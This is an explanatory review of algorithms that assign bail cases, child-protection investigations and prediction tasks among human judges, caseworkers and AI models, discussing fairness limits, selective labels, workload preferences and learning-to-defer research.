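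Among other responses, Valera and colleagues added a remark that they don't enforce any particular mechanism for reducing disparate impact, and that the program finds the solution with the highest utility within the limit. This is true, but the program can change release rates only by choosing which judge decides a case, so the remark doesn't answer the objection.

They also reported that, in the Florida data, the program reached the desired level of fairness by releasing fewer white defendants. They attribute this to the utility measure, which they say penalises releasing likely reoffenders more than detaining people who would not reoffend. But under the formula, releasing someone whose risk is 0.1 above c lowers utility by 0.1, and so does detaining someone whose risk is 0.1 below c. A likelier reason is that white defendants are the smaller group, at about 40%, so changing their release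 rate by a given amount takes fewer decisions that lower utility.

Whatever the cause, reaching equality this way benefits no defendant. If arrest data do exaggerate the risk of black defendants, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue, detaining more white defendants doesn't correct that error or get any black defendants out of jail.

The final paper also added the fallback options for rounds in which no assignment meets the limit. The first reviewer had asked how the charts treat such rounds, and the paper still doesn't include an explanation.

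In their rebuttal, Valera and colleagues proposed another constraint, that both groups get harsh and lenient judges at similar rates. The third reviewer replied that one group would get the harshest of the harsh judges and the harshest of the lenient ones. Suppose two harsh judges have thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4, and two lenient ones have 0.6 and 0.8. The program could send white defendants to the judges at 0.2 and 0.6 and black defendants to those at 0.4 and 0.8. Each group would have one harsh and one lenient judge, but white defendants would face the stricter judge of each kind.

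Even giving both groups identical sets of judges wouldn't solve this, because the program could still choose which defendant in each group gets the harsh judge. The reviewer concluded that removing disparate impact, as the paper defines it, always means holding some groups to lower standards. That is true whenever a single standard would break the limit. The published paper doesn't include the balancing constraint.

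Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) reached a similar conclusion about algorithms in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* Some training methods try to even out results while hiding each person's group from the finished program. If other facts about a person reveal their group, these methods still treat the groups differently, but indirectly. Similarly, spreading the different treatment over 60 judges makes it harder to see but doesn't remove it.

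It would probably face legal trouble in the United States too. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that race-specific thresholds may lead a court to release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. They expect courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, to such a rule. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) likewise finds a significant likelihood that prominent approaches to algorithmic fairness would violate the principle that the law should not classify people by race.

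### Choosing a judge for the expected decision

The objection to double standards applies only to the version with a fairness limit, and the third reviewer thought the version without one could be used in practice. The reviewer advised the authors to leave out disparate impact and focus on efficiency and on reducing the effects of biased judges.

That advice seems sound, but it leaves some problems. The shortage of judges, the invented thresholds and the flaws in the Florida file affect both versions. In both, the program also picks a judge because of the decision it expects from that judge, a concern the reviewers didn't raise. Macfarlane (2024), in *Constitutional Case Assignment*, describes random assignment as a supposed hallmark of the US federal courts, because it at least appears to stop anyone from deciding a case by choosing who hears it. A defendant who learned that a program had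 picked their judge for being likely to detain them would have an obvious complaint, even if detention was the right decision.

The complaint might not succeed in court. Macfarlane notes that parties have no right to random assignment in federal court, and that many assignments aren't random. Senior judges can choose which kinds of cases they take, and some court divisions have only one judge. In Macfarlane's view, the legality of an assignment rule depends on whether the court had the power to adopt it, not on whether it is fair. A court with that power might be able to adopt a matching program openly, though using race to predict a judge's decision could still trigger the constitutional test.

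Random assignment also provides a continuing natural experiment on how judges behave, which *Randomization in Adjudication* lists as one of the justifications for it. A matching program would give up this benefit. When judges receive similar mixes of cases, differences in their detention rates reflect differences between the judges themselves. Under a matching program, a judge may look harsh only because the program sent them high-risk defendants. The program can correct for this if its risk estimates are accurate and thresholds describe how judges decide, but a court would need some randomly assigned cases to check either assumption.

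## Evidence from real decision makers and from pools that include AI

Random assignment of cases to judges has let researchers test whether real experts differ only in their thresholds, as the 2018 model assumes. If they did, a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient colleague detains, plus the next-riskiest defendants. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work on bail inspired the model, found that the extra people detained by stricter judges in New York City came from the whole range of predicted risk. Judges might still share a ranking based on information missing from the file, but the study also estimated that using an algorithm's ranking could cut crime by up to 25% without more detention, which suggests that the judges' own rankings were much worse.

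Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found something similar among radiologists in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022). Doctors who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if doctors differed only in their thresholds. The researchers attribute 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions to skill.

### Reassigning child-protection investigators

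The closest test of reassignment on real decisions comes from Michigan, where child-protection investigators decide whether to place children in foster care. Offices assign most cases by rotation, giving each new case to the investigator at the top of a list, who then moves to the bottom. Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Reform for Task Allocation*, used 322,758 investigations by 908 investigators to estimate how well each investigator decides, then simulated a different way of assigning the cases.

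A false positive here is a child in foster care who would have been safe at home. A false negative is a child left at home who then suffers maltreatment. The records can't show false positives directly, because nobody sees what would have happened at home to a child in foster care. This is the selective labels problem, and rotation offers a partial way around it. Investigators in the same office get, on average, the same share S of children who would suffer maltreatment at home. Let P be an investigator's placement rate, and let FP and FN be the false positives and false negatives as shares of all their cases. Correct placements then make up S − FN of the cases, and the remaining placements are false positives:

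FP = P − (S − FN) = P + FN − S.

S is unknown, but it cancels out when two investigators are compared. In an example from the paper, one investigator places 2% of children and has 9% false negatives, while another places 3% and has 8%. Both pairs add up to 11%, so the two investigators have the same rate of false positives. The second investigator's additional placements reduced false negatives by an equal amount, one percentage point.

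The same comparison gives evidence that investigators differ in skill. If two investigators ranked children identically, the one who placed fewer would have at least as many false negatives. Baron and colleagues scored investigators on half their cases and checked the scores on the other half. Those who scored one standard deviation better than their office's average placed about 0.5 percentage points fewer children but had 1.1 points fewer false negatives. By the formula, they also had 1.6 points fewer false positives, a reduction of about 70%.

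A single threshold per investigator can't produce this pattern. Separate thresholds for different groups could produce some of it, if the weaker investigators were too harsh with one group and too lenient with another. The September 2024 version of *Mechanism Reform* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024) explicitly left open how much of an investigator's performance comes from information and how much from preferences, since an assignment program depends only on the results.

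An office can't give every case to its best investigators, so reassignment helps only if different investigators are better at different cases. Baron and colleagues used a machine-learning model to label the riskiest quarter of cases as high-risk. On these cases, investigators whose relative advantage in high-risk cases was one standard deviation greater had 2.0 points fewer false negatives and 2.3 points fewer false positives. The differences on low-risk cases were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Baron and colleagues describe these investigators as worse on them.

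They count an unnecessary placement as four times as bad as a missed case of maltreatment. Placing a child is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.8, which makes their measure equivalent to the 2018 utility with c = 0.8. They chose the ratio partly because investigators place 3.2% of children, while 16.4% of those left at home face another investigation within six months. They are thus inferring the agency's values from its current behaviour, which may itself be mistaken. However, the ranking of investigators changes little if the weight on missed maltreatment is halved or doubled.

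### What the investigators want

The 2018 model does not account for what judges think of their caseloads. This omission matters in Michigan, where a chance rise of one standard deviation in the average risk of investigators' caseloads increased the rate at which they left by nearly 150%. In a survey, investigators said they would take an average of 3.6 low-risk cases to get rid of one high-risk case, but their answers varied widely.

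Baron and colleagues simulated giving high-risk cases to the investigators who handle them best, while keeping each person's number of cases fixed. In the latest simulation, 27% of investigators would lose at least a tenth of their welfare, which is measured by weighting each person's cases by how burdensome that person finds them. The figure was 22% in the September 2024 version. The losses are largest for investigators who are good at high-risk cases but dislike them, so this policy could make skilled staff harder to keep.

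Their plan avoids this by offering trades. Each investigator starts with the mix of cases that rotation would give, say five high-risk and five low-risk. The office then offers each person two personal exchange rates, one for taking on more high-risk cases and one for giving them up. An investigator might be able to swap all five low-risk cases for two more high-risk ones. Someone who finds a high-risk case twice as burdensome as a low-risk one would accept, since the two new cases would be as much of a burden as four low-risk ones. Someone who finds it three times as burdensome would refuse. The rates encourage people to take the cases they handle well, and nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off. In practice, investigators would report their preferences once, and a program would work out the trades.

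The estimated gains have grown since the paper's first version, *Mechanism Reform* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, April 2024), which used a smaller sample.

| Version | Investigations | False positives | False negatives | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 278,089 | −10% | −1% | −1% |
| September 2024 | 322,758 | −11% | −1% | −2% |
| September 2025 | 322,758 | −14% | −1.5% | −2.6% |

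The latest increase seems to come from the new survey of preferences. When Baron and colleagues instead assume that everyone finds a high-risk case between one and two times as burdensome as a low-risk one, false positives still fall by 11%. If the office knew each person's preferences exactly, the reduction would be 39%, so most of the potential gain is lost because preferences are private.

All these figures come from simulations. The simulations assume that investigators would perform as well as before on each type of case, even with many more cases of that type. They also treat another investigation within six months as a sign of maltreatment, although some maltreatment goes unreported and some reports are unfounded. The 14% depends on an estimate of the original number of false positives. The plan would have avoided about 1,000 false positives and 750 false negatives over nearly nine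 years.

This plan chooses investigators who make fewer mistakes on a type of case, and assigns cases at random within each type. The 2018 program instead chooses an investigator because of the decision they are expected to make in a particular case, which is harder to defend to the family concerned. The main results don't include racial gaps, so they don't show whether reassignment would make placements more or less even between groups.

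An agency could also keep the assignments unchanged and give its workers better information. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, showing workers an algorithm's risk prediction improved children's outcomes and reduced racial disparities. The workers directed investigations towards riskier children without opening more overall. This suggests that part of the problem was workers' judgement of risk.

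Some agencies may reject any plan that makes workloads unequal. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) treats balance as a requirement and gives caseworkers play money to buy chances of getting the cases they prefer. The program adjusts their budgets so everyone's expected workload is the same. This serves the workers' preferences, but it could harm children if workers prefer cases they handle badly. Highsmith therefore suggests using existing records and a one-question survey to predict whether the system would help or harm children. In simulations with about twenty workers, the prediction was right about 90% of the time.

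### A model as one more expert

An AI model can join the pool as another expert. In the 2018 graph, it would be one extra point on the judges' side, or one point per waiting case, since software can take many cases at once. But the 2018 program is already given every defendant's risk, so without a fairness limit, the judges would add nothing once the model joined. A mixed pool is useful only if people are right about some cases that the model gets wrong. The program then has to learn which experts are accurate on which cases, not just how strict each one is.

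Researchers study this problem as learning to defer, in which a system decides which cases a model handles and which go to a person. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021), Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi trained a classifier together with a rule for passing cases to several people, and tested the system on simulated experts with different biases. Alves and colleagues (2024) added a limit on each expert's workload.

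DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, describe a common two-stage version. The developer first trains a model, then freezes it and treats it as one expert among several. A second program learns to choose one expert for each case, with a penalty of 1 if that expert is wrong and 0 otherwise. The developer can add a fee for using a particular expert. Training usually requires every expert's answer to every example, which is expensive. DeSalvo and colleagues ask at most one expert per example, and they report the same accuracy with less than 40% of the usual queries.

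Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, come closer to the 2018 setting, because their program learns about the experts while assigning cases to them. Each expert, human or machine, has a fixed share of the work. If the program knew how accurate expert a is on cases with features x, written μ(a, x), the best rule would be to choose the expert with the highest

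μ(a, x) − λ(a),

where λ(a) is a price for using that expert's limited capacity.

Suppose a doctor is 95% accurate on blurry scans and 96% on clear ones, while a model is 70% accurate on blurry scans and 95% on clear ones. Blurry scans make up 30% of the work, and the doctor can take 30% of all scans. If each score is accuracy minus a penalty of 0.1 for using the doctor, the doctor scores 0.85 on blurry scans against the model's 0.70, but 0.86 on clear scans against the model's 0.95. The doctor therefore gets all the blurry scans, and overall accuracy is 95%. Assigning 30% of scans to the doctor at random would give about 90%. The doctor is more accurate than the model on both kinds of scan, so the assignment depends on the size of the doctor's advantage, as it does for the investigators in Michigan.

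In practice, the program has to learn both how accurate each expert is and how large a penalty to apply when considering them for a case. To set the penalties, it keeps a tally for each expert. For someone with a 20% share, the tally rises by 0.8 whenever they get a case and falls by 0.2 whenever someone else does, but never below zero. The penalty is the tally multiplied by a constant, 0.5 in the main experiments, so an expert who has recently had too many cases is less likely to be chosen for a while.

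One experiment paired a person with VGG-19, a 2014 image-recognition network, to sort noisy pictures into 16 categories. The program assigned each picture to one of them based only on how noisy it was. One of the two was right 77% of the time and the other 86%. Compared with random assignment at the same workloads, the program reduced the error rate by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the method and how the pictures were divided between the two. The person's answers came from an existing dataset, and the 2,000 tasks were 200 pictures repeated ten times, so the experiment doesn't show how someone would respond to getting only the hard pictures all day.

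The reductions ranged from 0.6 to 10.7 points across all eight datasets, most of which pair one AI model with another. Many of the models are old or deliberately weakened. If a model is better than the person at everything, the rule still works, but it sends the person the cases where their involvement does the least harm. The person gets cases only because their share is fixed.

Wu and colleagues also tried assigning cases in batches, as the 2018 program does, using a matching-type algorithm. Batches of 100 did slightly better than single cases, but very large batches did worse because the program had to wait too long before learning from the results.

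### Why best guesses worked this time

Single best guesses about the experts did about as well as posterior sampling in these experiments. Under Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper, a program that relies on best guesses can leave a good judge idle forever, but here every expert was guaranteed a share of the work. Wu and colleagues suggest that this guarantee forces the program to keep trying everyone, so it keeps learning even when it doesn't set out to explore.

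Their prices would also stop the program from always choosing judge 1, as it did in the proof of Proposition 1 because it wrongly predicted that judge 2 would release everybody. If each judge had a half share, every case that judge 1 took would raise judge 1's price by 0.25. Judge 1 can gain at most 0.5 on any case, so judge 2 would get a case by the third round. Judge 2 would detain that defendant, giving the program evidence that its prediction was wrong.

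Wu and colleagues prove a √T bound on regret for posterior sampling. It depends on the number of experts and the uncertainty about them, rather than on the number of possible assignments, which is 10^34 in the 2018 bound. But the proof requires the price constant to shrink as the number of cases grows, while the experiments kept it fixed, and the bound doesn't cover using best guesses instead of posterior samples. There is also no guarantee that an expert without a workload limit, as a cheap AI model might be, will keep getting cases.

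Their method limits only workloads. It doesn't limit how much decisions differ between groups of people, so it doesn't replace the fairness half of the 2018 paper.

It also assumes that the program is told the right answer after every case, whoever decided it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to human experts, where the program learns whether the model was right only if an expert checks. Relying on best guesses can then fail again, because if the first few checked answers at some confidence level happen to be correct, the program may start accepting all such answers and never get the checks that would show many are wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough checks have come in. Their method also penalizes longer queues for the experts,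 whom they assume are always right.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Bail data has the same kind of gap, because a court sees whether someone reoffends only if it releases them. The 2018 paper avoids the problem by assuming that risk is known. In practice, a court would have to estimate risk from the people it released, who may differ from those it detained. If judges detain defendants who seem dangerous in the courtroom, the defendants they release will be safer than detained defendants with identical files, and a model trained on the released group will underestimate the risk of the detained group.

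For comparing judges, random assignment solves much of this problem. The reasoning that Baron and colleagues apply to investigators also works for the 2018 utility, which can be written as

u = S − FN − cP,

where P is now a judge's detention rate and FN is the share of all the judge's defendants who go free and reoffend. S is the same for every judge, so a court can rank its judges without estimating anyone's risk. Let c = 0.5. A judge who detains 30% and has 12% false negatives loses 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27 relative to S, while one who detains 40% and has 10% loses 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. The first judge does better. But this ranks judges only on average, and the matching program also needs a risk for each defendant.

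Valera later worked on selective labels directly in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2020), with Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and others. They studied decisions such as loans, where the lender learns whether someone repays only after lending to them. They showed that predicting repayment from such data and applying a fixed cutoff can be worse for both utility and fairness. A lender who wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant never gets the data that would correct the mistake, much as the program in Proposition 1 never tests judge 2.

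Their remedy is to make decisions partly random, so everyone has some chance of a loan, and to give more weight to outcomes that were unlikely to be seen. If one type of applicant had a one in ten chance of a loan, each repayment or default in that group counts ten times. These weights can make the learned rules unstable. In *Don't Throw It Away!* (2022), Rateike, Majumdar, Valera and colleagues reduced the instability by also learning from the files of rejected applicants, without knowing whether they would have repaid.

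Both papers study how to learn a single decision rule, without a pool of human experts. In bail decisions, the remedy would mean releasing some defendants at random even though the court's own estimates favour detention. A varied pool of judges already provides some of the same information, because lenient judges release people whom strict ones would detain. A matching program would preserve this source of information only if it sometimes sent high-risk defendants to lenient judges, which lowers utility whenever the risk estimates are right.
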